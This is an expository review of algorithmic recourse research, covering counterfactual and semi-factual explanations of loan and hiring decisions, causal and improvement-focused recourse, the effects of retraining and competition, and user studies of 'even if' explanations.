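An action set usually describes what people in general can change. Most people can ask for a smaller loan, but someone who needs a car to get to work can't ask for a loan that covers only half its price. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) lets each person rule out changes to some features and rank or score the rest by how hard they are to change.

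They tested the effect on partly synthetic loan data with four features that people can normally change: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. Because they had generated the data, they knew the true causal equations and could search thoroughly for each person's best action. They required the resulting profile to be at least as plausible as the person's current one.

| Features the person can change | People with a working recommendation | Average cost |
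|---|---|---|
| All 4 | 95.9% | 0.057 |
| 3 | 79.6% | 0.070 |
| 2 | 53.9% | 0.078 |
| 1 | 22.0% | 0.077 |

Budde and colleagues describe the effect on cost as minor, but the average costs exclude anyone for whom the program could no longer find a working recommendation. The success rates, in the first column of results, are more important. Dropping the plausibility requirement raised them, but they still fell as people ruled out more features.

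Budde and colleagues also trained a neural network to produce recommendations much faster than the full search. The network found a working recommendation for 83.6% of people who could change only one feature, but only about a quarter of the resulting profiles were as plausible as the originals, compared with 89% when people could change all four features.

Preferences reduced the search's success less than outright exclusions did. When people ranked the four features without ruling any out, the thorough search still succeeded for 95.9% of them. The share of people told to change their least preferred feature fell from 61% to between 39% and 49%, depending on how steeply the penalty rose with difficulty. That is still a large share if some of them ranked a feature last because they could not change it. A lender that collects preferences should therefore ask separately which changes are impossible.

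Constraints like these also affect fairness. Ustun and colleagues had already found that the difficulty of recourse could differ between men and women even when the model did not use gender. Budde and colleagues let each person in their loan data change only two features, either income and savings or the loan's amount and duration, and made one group more likely to get the first pair and the other more likely to get the second. They then added a made-up race label that had no effect on any other feature. When they assigned the first pair to 90% of white people and 5% of non-white people, the difficulty and plausibility of recourse differed by race. Recourse was already harder for women than for men, and non-white women had the worst results.

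An audit that assumed everyone could change the same four features would have found no racial difference here. But Budde and colleagues built the inequality into the data and drew all the constraints at random instead of asking real people. Their study shows that such a disparity can go unnoticed, but it doesn't measure how common or large the disparity is among actual borrowers.

### Comparing the methods

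Researchers have usually tested recourse methods on different data and with different measures, which makes the results hard to compare. In *Recourse Bench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on 27 methods, using four datasets and four types of predictive model. Not every method works with every model, so they had about 200 combinations, and they tested each one on up to 50 people with an unfavourable prediction.

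They found no method that was best overall. The table gives some of their results for a credit dataset with 20 features. DiCE, described earlier, searches for a varied set of counterfactuals. CoGS searches for changes to few features, FACE moves towards real people whom the model approves, and ROAR is designed to find changes that will still work after the model is updated. The last three columns are for the neural network.

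| Method | Success, linear model | Success, neural network | Features changed | Distance to similar real cases | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 100% | 70% | 7.9 | 0.21 | 38 s |
| DiCE | 100% | 100% | 7.8 | 0.32 | 349 s |
| CoGS | 100% | 98% | 1.3 | 0.39 | 1.5 s |
| FACE | 86% | 90% | 6.4 | 0.15 | 1.2 s |
| ROAR | 100% | 100% | 20.0 | 1.24 | 61 s |

Counterfactuals from CoGS would be the easiest to follow because they usually change only one feature, but they look less like real cases than those from FACE, which change about six. On the neural network, Wachter and colleagues' method failed for 30% of people, while DiCE succeeded for everyone. A lender using only Wachter and colleagues' method might have told those people that they had no options.

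Several methods did much worse on the neural network than on the linear model. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, one method's success rate fell from 100% to 38% and another's from 100% to 0%. Ahmed and colleagues warn against testing new methods only on simple models. They mostly used each method's published settings, and tuning could change how the methods rank.

"Success" in these tests means only that the prediction changed, so a score of 100% does not show that anyone could follow a method's advice. ROAR altered all 20 features in the credit data, including sex and age group, which Ahmed and colleagues had marked as immutable. It also altered all seven features in COMPAS, including race. The researchers discuss the burden on a user who would have to change every feature, but the problem appears to be worse, because some of those changes are impossible.

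The benchmark also leaves methods based on structural causal models to future work. Its figures measure how well programs find a profile that the model would approve, not whether a person who acted on the advice would end up with that profile.

### Advice without a causal model

The obvious objection to causal recourse is that lenders rarely know how the parts of an applicant's finances affect one another. In the paper with the salary example, Karimi and colleagues accept this but reply that it applies to any method that recommends actions. Even a method without a causal model makes the causal assumption that changing one feature doesn't change the others. In the later survey, Karimi and colleagues argue that recourse should aim first at recommendations, but find that most methods produce contrastive explanations, partly because those require fewer assumptions.

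More data won't fully solve the problem. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, proved that if an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee recourse without knowing the true equations. Their proof uses two causal models that no survey or experiment could tell apart. In both, each person has a hidden number, equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to K. A certain action sets a feature to that number in the first model and to K minus that number in the second. Across a population, the two models produce the same spread of results. But for a person whose hidden number is 0, the first predicts a value of 0 and the second a value of K, and the loan may depend on which is right. To find out, a researcher would have to see the same person both with and without the action.

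Karimi and colleagues offer two alternatives that give up the guarantee. Both need a causal graph, which an expert can often draw. The graph shows which features affect which others, but not by how much.

Their first method considers many possible sets of equations that fit the data, assuming that personal differences are added on and follow a bell curve. Each action then has a range of possible outcomes. If the model approves scores above 0.5, the method requires the average outcome to exceed 0.5 by a chosen multiple of the standard deviation. With a multiple of one and a standard deviation of 0.1, the average must be at least 0.6, so an action that averages 0.55 is not safe enough. A more cautious lender can choose a larger multiple, though the recommended actions will tend to require more effort.

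The second method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the action's average effect on people similar to the applicant, which can be wrong for an individual. Beretta gives the example of a drug that helps 90% of patients and harms the other 10%. A doctor who can't tell the two groups apart is right to give the drug, even though it will harm some patients.

In tests on synthetic and partly synthetic loan data, Karimi and colleagues found both methods more reliable than a single best guess at the equations, which often led to recommendations that failed or required larger changes than necessary. The second method did better when the first one's assumptions were wrong. Neither method can be expected to work if the expert drew the graph incorrectly.

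A lender with no causal model can still make A a narrower promise, that A will get the loan under the present rule if A's debt is 20 and A still earns 54, still asks for 40 and is still 65. Ustun and colleagues recommend adding such conditions, because a short list of changes can mislead someone who unknowingly alters a feature not on the list. They also suggest asking for slightly more change than the minimum, to leave a margin for such accidents. Either precaution would help A. The condition on income, for example, would show A that selling the garage might lead the lender to refuse the loan.

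## Whether the advice still works after people follow it

By the time A has reduced the debt to 20, the lender may have changed its rule, and A's other figures may have changed too. Even if neither has changed and A gets the loan, A may be no more likely to repay it than before.

### Changing the prediction but not the fact

Suppose A borrows 20 from a brother and uses it to pay the bank. If the brother's loan isn't in any credit record, A's recorded debt falls to 20 and the lender approves the application. A still owes 40 in total, so A's ability to repay hasn't changed.

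*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2023) distinguishes acceptance, which is a more favorable prediction, from improvement, which is a change for the better in the actual condition being predicted. Gaming is acceptance without improvement. In the paper's example, a hospital uses a model to predict which visitors without a test certificate have Covid. A coughing visitor could get in by taking cough drops, which suppress the symptom and change the prediction but leave the visitor just as infectious. Vaccination can also change the prediction, but it does so by lowering the risk of infection.

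Causal recourse, described earlier, does not prevent gaming. It works out how an action affects a person's other features, but its goal is still a better prediction. König and colleagues add the fact itself to the causal model and require the action to change that:

> Find the action a that minimises cost(a, x), subject to P(Y = 1 after doing a, given x) ≥ γ

Here Y = 1 means the good outcome is real (the visitor has no infection, or the borrower will repay), and γ is the required confidence, such as 95%. Only an action that affects a cause of Y can raise this probability, so the method never recommends cough drops.

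As with causal recourse, a causal graph alone gives only an average for similar people. The hospital could tell a visitor how well vaccination works for people in the same postcode, but it would need a full structural causal model to account for the visitor's own symptoms.

If the model is accurate after people act, improvement also leads to acceptance. Suppose the model accepts scores above t and the average score after the action is γ. Accepted people score at most 1 and refused people at most t, so the share accepted must be at least (γ − t)/(1 − t). With t = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, at least 90% are accepted. König and colleagues suggest telling people this probability along with the advice.

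The tests of improvement-focused recourse used simulated data with known causal equations. Where people could easily game the model, ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse led to almost no improvement. In a hiring example, both methods recommended only changes to the applicant's profile on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Improvement-focused recourse recommended a degree or more work experience. Its advice took more effort, with an average score of about 4.2, compared with 1.3 to 1.8 for the other methods. But other models with similar accuracy were unlikely to accept people who had followed the easier advice.

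The hospital could instead make its model rely less on symptoms, but symptoms are good evidence of infection, so the model would become less accurate. König and colleagues also argue that a guarantee for people who game the model commits an organisation to decisions it knows are wrong. I find this argument convincing for infection and loan repayment, where there is a definite fact to improve. It is weaker for hiring because, as they acknowledge, what the model is supposed to predict is vague.

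Advice to take cough drops wrongly assumes that stopping a cough also removes the infection it is evidence of. An explanation meant to help someone understand the decision doesn't need that assumption. "If you had not been coughing, the model would have let you in" correctly explains the refusal. If a model refuses someone because of a spurious link between infection and country of origin, König and colleagues recommend adding a counterfactual that changes the country, so that the person can contest the decision.

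### Retraining on people who followed the advice

Organisations regularly retrain their models, and the new data may include people who followed the old model's advice. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) study when the advice still works after this retraining. They call advice performatively valid if the best possible updated model still accepts everyone whom the original model would have accepted once they had followed it. This must hold however much of the new data comes from people who followed the advice.

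Their main example is a company that selects software engineers to interview. Its model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or a very active GitHub account. A degree teaches people about software, so it should remain good evidence when more applicants have one. GitHub activity is an effect of being a good programmer, and people can fake it with tools that post changes every day. If many applicants do this, the updated model will learn to ignore the activity and reject them.

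Recommending only changes to causes isn't always enough. König and colleagues construct a case in which half the applicants to a company have a degree. Each applicant also has a level of autonomy, which the company cannot observe and which is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and those without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among those without one, only the qualified are.

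The model accepts all the graduates, because 55% of them are qualified, and refuses only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom have autonomy of 0.55 or less. If the refused people get degrees, they will look exactly like the other graduates, but only 18% of them will be qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the data, the qualified share of graduates drops to 43% and the updated model refuses every graduate, including those who never needed advice. Improvement-focused recourse could avoid this with a full causal model, which would estimate a refused applicant's chance of becoming qualified at 18%. With only a causal graph, it would use the average of 55%.

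König and colleagues proved that advice about causes survives retraining under either of two conditions. The first is that the unobserved influences are new each time, as in their example of a psychiatric patient who asks to spend a day outside, where the risk depends partly on that day's weather. The second is that a person's features give the same information about the unobserved influences before and after the action, as they do when the influences simply add to the outcome. If neither condition holds, the advice is guaranteed to survive in general only if the model ignores effects such as GitHub activity, and ignoring them may make it much less accurate.

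In their experiments, a third of the data for the updated model came from people who had followed advice. On college admissions data, these people's acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% if the advice came from ordinary counterfactuals or causal recourse. With improvement-focused recourse, the rate did not fall in any experiment. The researchers deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the 80% fall shows how badly things can go and is not a forecast. However, Altmeyer, Giovan and colleagues (2023) also found, in simulations with several counterfactual methods, that the changes in data and models were large enough to hinder recourse in some situations.

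An organisation can also plan for the retraining. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, describe it as a loop:

1. The lender has a linear model with weights w. It recommends the action that raises a person's score the most after subtracting the cost. If costs grow with the square of the change, this action is a = (κ/2) C⁻¹Gw. The matrix C contains the costs, G describes how a change in one feature affects the others, and a higher κ means that people can make larger changes.
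2. People take the action, which changes their features and may also change their true outcomes.
3. The lender fits new weights to the changed data and returns to the first step.

If the third step produces the weights that the lender already had, the model is stable and its advice remains correct after retraining. Avasarala and colleagues proved that the loop settles on a stable model if κ is small enough, but the proof covers only values below about 0.00000001, so it is little help in predicting when the loop will settle in practice. On partly synthetic loan data, the loop settled quickly when κ was low but did not settle when κ was 5, 10 or 15. On credit card records from Taiwan, it settled within a few rounds at every value of κ they tried.

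On the changed data, the stable model made smaller errors than a model fitted without regard to the advice, and its advantage grew with κ. These results depend on knowing the causal equations, and the researchers generated the outcome scores with formulas. A stable model may still reward some gaming, because the recommended action raises the predicted score but not necessarily the true outcome.

Advice based on one model may not work if the model is retrained before the person applies again. Retraining doesn't affect the explanation of the original decision, because the old model made that decision.

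### Why good advice can make a model less accurate

Even when people really improve, a model can make more mistakes after they follow its advice. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven point out in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (2024) that the closest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, where an accurate model is least certain. Suppose a lender refuses 100 applicants who each have a 10% chance of repaying, and all of them follow advice that moves them to the boundary, where the chance is 50%. If the lender then approves them all, its expected number of wrong decisions rises from 10 to 50.

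| Situation | Decision | Would repay | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | Refusal | 10 | 10 |
| After the advice, with real improvement | Approval | 50 | 50 |
| After the advice, with no improvement | Approval | 10 | 90 |

Fokkema and colleagues proved that the error rate of the best possible classifier rises whether or not people who follow the advice really improve, provided that its boundary lies at a 50% chance of either outcome and at least some refused people follow the advice. In a simulation where all refused people followed the advice and really improved, the error rate rose from 11% to 30%. Without improvement, it would have been 50%. Errors also rose in most of their experiments on real data.

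They conclude that recourse is not reliably beneficial and needs rethinking. But error rates count a wrongful refusal and a default as equally bad. In the second row of the table, the lender makes five times as many mistakes, yet 40 more people can repay and 50 have loans they can afford. The other 50 have loans they will default on, which may leave them worse off than a refusal would have. I think this is mainly an argument against advice that takes applicants only as far as the decision boundary. Improvement-focused recourse with a confidence of 95% would lead to about five wrong decisions but require more effort from applicants.

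When the purpose is to understand the model's decision, the boundary is still the right place to look for an explanation. A counterfactual exactly on the boundary shows where the decision switches, whether or not the person would be a safe borrower there.

A lender that expects to lose accuracy may respond in ways that hurt applicants. Fokkema and colleagues show that such a lender has a reason to make its model stricter in advance. If applicants only game the model, the stricter model restores the old error rate, but people must do extra work to get the decisions they would have got anyway. A lender may also give no advice. Chen, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that self-interested decision-makers would often withhold recourse, and that subsidies would lead them to offer it more often.

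### When places are limited

So far, the lender has approved everyone who scores high enough. Suppose instead that it can make only 40 loans to 100 applicants. The 40th-highest score is 20, and the other 39 successful applicants all score above 21. Any refused applicant who raised their score to 21 would get a loan if nobody else changed. But if 30 of them did, only one would get a loan, and the person who scored 20 would lose theirs.

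Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, studies this problem with a scoring model that never changes. When applicants improve, the organisation has to raise its threshold to keep the number of acceptances the same. In Jabbari's experiments, advising people to reach the old threshold led them to put in effort but barely increased the share who got in. Whatever the advice, if an organisation accepts 40% of applicants, at most two thirds of those it refused can get in next time, and only if it refuses everyone it accepted before.

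Jabbari's method predicts how the threshold will move, then chooses whom to advise and what score each person should aim for. Personal targets led to the highest acceptance rates but often required more effort than one target for everyone. On census data about income, raising the limit on each person's effort from 0.25 to 1.5 increased the share of refused people who were later accepted from 9.6% to 51.4%, and average effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11. At the higher limit, one target for everyone led to about the same acceptance rate with an average effort of only 0.61.

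The method also advises some people not to try. In one simulation, advising everyone who could reach their target, instead of only a selected group, raised the average effort by half, from 0.148 to 0.223, but increased the acceptance rate only from 13.9% to 14.4%. Selecting whom to advise can therefore save people from wasted effort, but it may do so unequally. On another census dataset, the method advised 84% of eligible men to act and 67% of eligible women. Acceptance rose by about 23 percentage points for men and 11 for women. Jabbari had not made equality one of the method's goals.

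On German credit data, advice worked better for each person who followed it when fewer people did. When everyone followed their advice, 31.2% of refused applicants were accepted. When only half did, 20.9% were accepted, about two thirds as many.

Ordinary recourse assumes that the threshold does not depend on what other applicants do, which is false when they compete for a limited number of loans. The counterfactual is still true of the original decision, because the applicant would have got a loan if they had scored 21 and everyone else's score had stayed the same. But it is an incomplete explanation, since an applicant who hears only about their own debt doesn't learn that the number of loans and the other applicants' scores determined how low that debt had to be.

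### When a person's circumstances change

Even with the same model and the same threshold, a person may get a different result the second time for reasons that nobody recorded. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a student who fails an exam and can retake it two weeks later. The university advises the student to attend office hours, where teaching assistants help with preparation. The score follows this equation, and 1 is a pass:

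> Score = office hours + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

Office hours count as 1 if the student attends and 0 otherwise. The other three quantities are hidden, and each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The student did not attend and scored 0. Earlier causal methods assume that all the hidden quantities stay the same, so they predict that attending would raise the score to 1 and guarantee a pass. But only ability is likely to be the same in two weeks. If stress and sleep vary as they did before, the chance of passing, given only the first score and the attendance record, is 50%. If students are typically more stressed and sleep less before a retake, with each average worse by 1, the chance falls to about 14%.

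Plečko and colleagues call the more favourable case post-recourse stability. The lasting influences stay the same, and the temporary ones vary as they did before. An organisation can then learn from its existing records how people with given features usually do. It still can't tell how closely one person's second result will follow the first, because the records contain each person only once. To estimate this, it has to try different assumptions or collect data on the same people before and after they act. If conditions are not stable, it needs the before-and-after data.

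They applied this to records of 10,459 people who had sought credit against their homes. For some refused applicants, they simulated better repayment records and lower use of available credit. The weaker the assumed link between a person's first and second results, the more widely the predicted outcomes varied. The dataset contained no real second applications, so they simulated these too. When they made the simulated conditions unstable, a method that learned from before-and-after data came closer to the true outcomes than one that assumed stability.

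A change in a person's hidden circumstances between applications can help advice keep working after the model is retrained, as in the example of the psychiatric patient, because an earlier refusal then gives no information about those circumstances at the next application. But the same change means that following the advice makes success only probable for the individual, since a guarantee assumes that the person who applies again is the same in every way except for the recommended change. The counterfactual about the first exam doesn't need that assumption, because it says the student would have passed by attending office hours, given their ability, stress and sleep that day.

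## Semi-factuals used to show what a decision does not depend on

Counterfactuals show which changes would have altered a decision. Someone who wants to understand a model may also use semi-factuals to see which changes would have made no difference, such as a smaller loan request in applicant A's case.

### The largest change that makes no difference

Most semi-factual methods look for the largest change to one feature that does not change the decision, while keeping the other features the same or nearly the same. In their survey, Aryal and Keane add that the changed case should be plausible and that the listener should find the statement surprising, perhaps because they expected the change to matter.

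Surprise is more important than it may seem. Without it, the lender could tell A, "Even if you owed ten times as much, we would still have refused you." That is a very large change and the statement is true, but A learns nothing from it. A useful semi-factual has to move the person towards the decision boundary. For A, the largest changes in that direction are:

| Feature | A's value | Furthest value at which the lender still refuses | Change |
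|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 40 | Almost 0 | Almost 100% |
| Debt | 40 | Just over 20 | Just under 50% |
| Income | 54 | Just under 64 | Just under 19% |
| Age | 65 | Just over 60 | Just under 8% |

The last three rows add almost nothing to A's counterfactuals. "Even if you owed 21" and "if only you owed 20" describe the same point on the boundary from opposite sides. The row for the loan adds more, because changing only the loan amount, even to zero, would not have changed the decision. With a simple rule like this one, semi-factuals are most informative about features that could not have changed the decision on their own.

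### From past cases to neural networks

The idea comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which a program decides a new case by looking up similar past ones. According to Aryal and Keane's survey, Doyle and colleagues argued in 2004 that showing a more extreme past case is often a more convincing explanation than showing the most similar one. If a program recommends sending home a patient with a moderate temperature, a doctor may doubt this less after hearing that the hospital safely discharged someone with a much higher temperature. Doyle and colleagues had to score by hand how persuasive each difference between cases was, and had to revise the scores halfway through one of their user tests.

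Later methods avoided the handwritten scores. In 2006, Cummins and Bridge started from the most similar past case with the opposite outcome, then looked for a case that lay between it and the new case and shared the new case's outcome. In 2009, Nugent and colleagues fitted a simple model to the cases around the new one, much as LIME does, and chose the neighbour that this model placed closest to the decision boundary.

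Kenny and Keane connected this work to the psychology of "even if" thinking and extended it to neural networks that classify images. Their program, PIECE, first picks the class that the image could most easily be mistaken for. It then finds features of the image that would have a probability below 5% in that class and changes them one at a time to their expected values, starting with the least probable. If it stops just before the network changes its answer, the result is a semi-factual. In one example, PIECE opens the loop of a handwritten 9 so far that the digit resembles a 4, but the network still classifies it as a 9.

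On 60 images of handwritten digits, PIECE produced semi-factuals further from the original images than two methods based on minimal edits did. By some measures, the images also became less plausible as the changes grew. Semi-factuals therefore have a conflict that counterfactuals do not, because larger changes are meant to make them more convincing but may make them less like real cases.

### Searching with or without a counterfactual

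In their survey, Aryal and Keane proposed a deliberately simple method called the most distant neighbour. It looks only at real past cases with the same decision. For each feature, it gives every such case a score:

> Score = (matching features ÷ all features) + (difference on the chosen feature ÷ largest such difference in the records)

Suppose the lender has also refused applicants C and D. C has the same age, income and debt as A but asked for a loan of 10. D asked for 5 but matches A only in age. The largest difference in loan size is 35, so C scores 3/4 + 30/35 = 1.61 and D scores 1/4 + 35/35 = 1.25. The program selects C, and the lender can say, "Even if you had asked for 10, we would have refused you, as we refused C."

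The program does this for every feature, in both directions, and keeps the case with the highest score. The formula doesn't favour changes towards the boundary. If the records included a refused applicant identical to A except for having the largest debt on file, that person would score 1.75, which is higher than C's score. The lender would then again be telling A that a larger debt wouldn't have helped.

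Other methods use a counterfactual as a guide. This makes intuitive sense, because a counterfactual shows which features can change the decision and in which direction. To find out whether the guidance helps, Aryal and Keane (2024), in *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys*, compared four guided methods with four unguided ones on seven datasets. They used five measures:

- Distance is how far the semi-factual is from the original case.
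- Plausibility is how close it is to a real case.
- Confusability is how easily it could be mistaken for a case with the other decision.
- Robustness is how little the semi-factual changes when the original case changes slightly.
- Sparsity is one divided by the number of features changed, so a score of 1 means a single change.

They concluded that guidance is not necessary. When they ranked the eight methods by average performance, guided and unguided ones alternated. An improved version of the most-distant-neighbour method, which gives more weight to changing few features, came first overall but only fourth for distance and sparsity and fifth for robustness. Methods that select real cases gave more plausible results than those that generate new ones.

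Their figures for the German credit data, which has 20 features, show a more serious problem than the choice of guide. The class-to-class blending in the table mixes 80% of a compressed version of the original case with 20% of a compressed counterfactual.

| Method | Guided by a counterfactual | Distance (higher is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most distant neighbour | No | 0.63 | 0.17 |
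| Nugent's local model | No | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| Kenny and Huang's search for gain | No | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Semi-factuals for refusals to predict | No | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| Cummins and Bridge's method | Yes | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Class-to-class blending | Yes | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| DiCE, adapted | Yes | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| PIECE, adapted | Yes | 0.08 | 0.61 |

The methods that move far change many features, roughly 6 for the most distant neighbour and 14 for blending, while those that change only one or two features barely move. DiCE falls somewhere in between. None of them makes a large change to one feature, as the definition requires. This is partly because the distance measure counts movement in every feature, so a method can score higher by changing more of them. An "even if" explanation that lists 14 changes would not help anyone see what a decision doesn't depend on.

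### How hard it is to find the largest change

Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, collected mathematical results on how much computation it takes to find such explanations. For linear models and decision trees, a program can find the largest change that does not alter the decision in a reasonable time, even when the model is large. For a standard type of neural network, the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proofs apply to features with separate values, such as yes or no, and leave open the case of continuous features, such as income.

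Some researchers define a semi-factual differently, as the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision whatever values the others take. A's income, debt and age form such a set. With those three fixed, the lender refuses A a loan of any size, and no smaller set guarantees refusal if incomes can be high enough. This guarantee is stronger than "even if you had asked for 10" because it covers every possible request. Such a set is also believed to be harder to find, because for neural networks the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists generally think is harder than NP.

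These results describe the worst case, and a quick search may still find a good semi-factual. A lender can check any single semi-factual by running the changed input through the model. If a larger change would also have left the decision the same, the semi-factual is weaker than it could have been, but it is still true. A counterfactual that changes more than necessary is a bigger problem for the person who hears it, because it exaggerates how much has to change. Artelt and colleagues also proved that, for several common types of model, no fast method can guarantee a counterfactual even roughly as good as the best one, unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly, which most computer scientists doubt. Nobody has yet established whether the same is true of semi-factuals.

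If the lender tells A that a request for 10 would have failed, A will assume that a request for 25 would have failed too. That is correct under the made-up rule, because a smaller loan always raises the score. But a black box might refuse 40 and 10 and approve 25, so a lender with such a model should test values between 10 and 40 before it says "even if".

### What a listener infers

Psychologists studied "even if" thinking before anyone used it to explain AI. In *Semifactual "even if" thinking*, McCloy and Byrne (2002) asked 367 students to imagine being an Olympic runner with a sprained ankle. The runner chooses a well-known painkiller over a newer one, suffers nausea and fatigue, and misses a medal by a tenth of a second. The students rated on a scale from 1 to 9 how much the choice of drug had led to this result.

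Students who completed a thought beginning "even if" before giving their ratings gave an average rating of 4.82, compared with 5.23 for those who completed one beginning "if only" and 5.67 for those who did neither. "Even if" thoughts reduced the rating compared with no such thought, while the average for "if only" thoughts was not reliably different from either of the others.

McCloy and Byrne also varied what the students read about other athletes who had taken the newer drug. This is closer to what happens when a lender gives an explanation, since the person reads about an alternative instead of having to imagine one. The effect was larger:

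| What the students read about the newer drug | Average causal rating | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| It had the same side effects | 4.26 | 4.08 |
| Nothing | 5.25 | 5.73 |
| It had no side effects | 6.23 | 6.78 |

McCloy and Byrne suggest that people who hear an "even if" statement keep two possibilities in mind, one where the runner took the old drug and one where the runner took the new one. The runner loses in both, so the choice of drug seems irrelevant. *Semifactual* (2008), a commentary on Byrne's later account, accepts that the account fits the data on how people reason but argues that it doesn't explain how they arrive at these possibilities.

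If applicants reason in the same way, A will correctly conclude that asking for 40 did not cause the refusal, but may wrongly conclude that this lender ignores loan size. Like a counterfactual, a semi-factual can also mislead someone who takes it as a claim about the world. In Aryal and Keane's example, a farmer hears that doubling the fertiliser would not increase the yield. If the statement comes from a model that has learned too little about fertiliser, the farmer may give up something that works.

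The inference can also fail when it concerns only the model and only one decision. Suppose applicant E is 71, earns 54, owes 62 and asks for 40. E's score is 54 − 31 − 4 − 32 = −13. Two semi-factuals are true of E:

| Statement | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Even if E owed nothing | 54 − 0 − 4 − 32 = 18 | Refusal |
| Even if E were 40 years old | 54 − 31 − 4 − 0 = 19 | Refusal |

E's score is 33 points short of 20. Debt lowers it by 31 points and age by 32, so either one alone keeps it below 20, and changing only one leaves the decision as it was. But someone who hears the first statement will probably think that debt was not the reason, and someone who hears the second will probably think the same of age. Someone who hears both may look for a third factor.

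A dishonest lender could exploit this if E suspects age discrimination, by truthfully replying that a 40-year-old with the same finances would not have got the loan either. Kenny and Keane see it as an advantage that semi-factuals can make a prediction seem incontestable and may soften bad news, but these effects could also discourage E from making a justified complaint. Aryal and Keane acknowledge in their survey that semi-factuals can dissuade people from questioning outcomes, so organisations could misuse them.

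### Adding the reason that the semi-factual leaves out

A semi-factual leaves the listener wondering what did decide the outcome. In 2026, Aryal and Keane published Informative Semi-factuals, a method that tries to answer that question. In their main example, Mark has a credit score of 550 and gets a loan of $20,000. An ordinary semi-factual explanation is that he would have got the loan even if he had asked for $65,000. The informative version adds "as you have a fair credit score".

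The method has three steps:

1. The program searches for cases with the same decision that change one feature, the key feature, as much as possible and the others as little as possible. It discards cases that are too unlikely given the data.
2. It draws a straight path from the original case to each candidate and places ten cases along it. At each one, it calculates how much every feature contributes to the decision.
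3. It chooses the candidate in which the key feature's support for the decision falls most consistently. It then names the other feature whose support rises most consistently, which is the hidden feature.

On Mark's path, the loan grows from $20,000 to $65,000 while his credit score stays at 550. As the loan grows, its size counts less in favour of acceptance. According to Aryal and Keane, the credit score meanwhile counts more, which keeps Mark on the acceptance side of the boundary. They call this a seesaw pattern. Requiring the key feature's support to fall also solves the problem of direction, because it rules out changes that only make the existing decision more secure.

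They examined 10,300 of the best semi-factuals from eight earlier methods and found the pattern in 9,175 (89%), with similar shares in all seven datasets (86% to 92%). The pattern is therefore common in good semi-factuals, but they did not report how often it appears in poor ones. It may be easy to find, since the program can choose whichever other feature rises most, and one of the datasets has 22 to choose from. In a further test on 38,223 cases, the new method produced the pattern almost every time in four of five datasets, as expected of a method that searches for it. Its semi-factuals also changed fewer features than the best earlier ones in all five datasets, which is better evidence for the method.

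#### Testing the pattern on the made-up lender

When B's request grows from 40 to 120, the loan subtracts 12 points from B's score instead of 4, and no other feature offsets the loss. Income still adds 54, debt still subtracts 20 and age still subtracts nothing, because the lender's score is a simple sum, in which an unchanged feature always contributes the same amount. B gets the larger loan because B began 10 points above the boundary and lost only 8.

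The pattern appears only if features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. Suppose the lender changes its rule to subtract 0.1 × loan only for people who owe less than 50, and 0.3 × loan for everyone else. B owes 40. Owing less than 50 saves B 8 points on a loan of 40 and 24 points on a loan of 120, so B's low debt becomes more valuable as the loan grows. Telling B, "Even if you asked for 120, we would approve you, because you owe less than 50," would now be informative. Someone who owed 50 but otherwise matched B would score −7 with that loan.

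Even when the score is a sum, features can also interact if the program explains the final decision or a probability instead of the score. For example, whether 8 extra points matter to a yes-or-no decision depends on how close the applicant's score already is to 20.

However, the program would probably miss the reason in B's case. It uses a version of SHAP that divides each feature's contribution into a part that belongs to the feature alone and parts that it shares with each other feature. Aryal and Keane keep only the first part, to see how each feature changes independently. Under the lender's new rule, everything that rises along B's path belongs to debt and loan size jointly, so the program would record no change for debt. The part that belongs to an unchanged feature alone can change only when three or more features interact. The random forests that Aryal and Keane tested are made of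 many decision trees and can easily contain such interactions, but the method cannot detect the simplest kind of hidden reason, an interaction between only two features.

The program's measure of a trend creates another problem. The formal definition uses the total change in a feature's contribution between the ends of the path. The program instead uses Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of points on the path and subtracts the share of pairs that fall from the share that rise. A contribution that rises from 0.100 to 0.101, 0.102 and 0.103 gets the maximum score of 1. One that goes from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 gets 0.67, although its total rise is a hundred times larger. The program may therefore name a feature whose contribution rises steadily but by too little to matter much.

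The word "because" also implies more than the method checks. In one sample item, Cora, who is 57, has asked for $14,318. The bank tells her that it would have rejected a request for $1,397 too, "because your Age is 57". If that is right, it is useful to Cora and to any auditor. But the method does not test whether the bank would have accepted a younger Cora. In E's case it would not have. A lender can find out by changing the age and running the model again, and it should do so before it gives age as the reason.

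#### Which version people prefer

Aryal and Keane tested their explanations in two studies with 15 people each. Participants read 32 descriptions of loan applications, half of them successful, and chose which of two pieces of feedback would be more useful to the customer.

| Study | Choice | Accepted loans | Refused loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Semi-factual with the hidden feature, over one without it | 69% | 80% |
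| 2 | Semi-factual that the method rates as good, over one it rates as poor | 69% | 81% |

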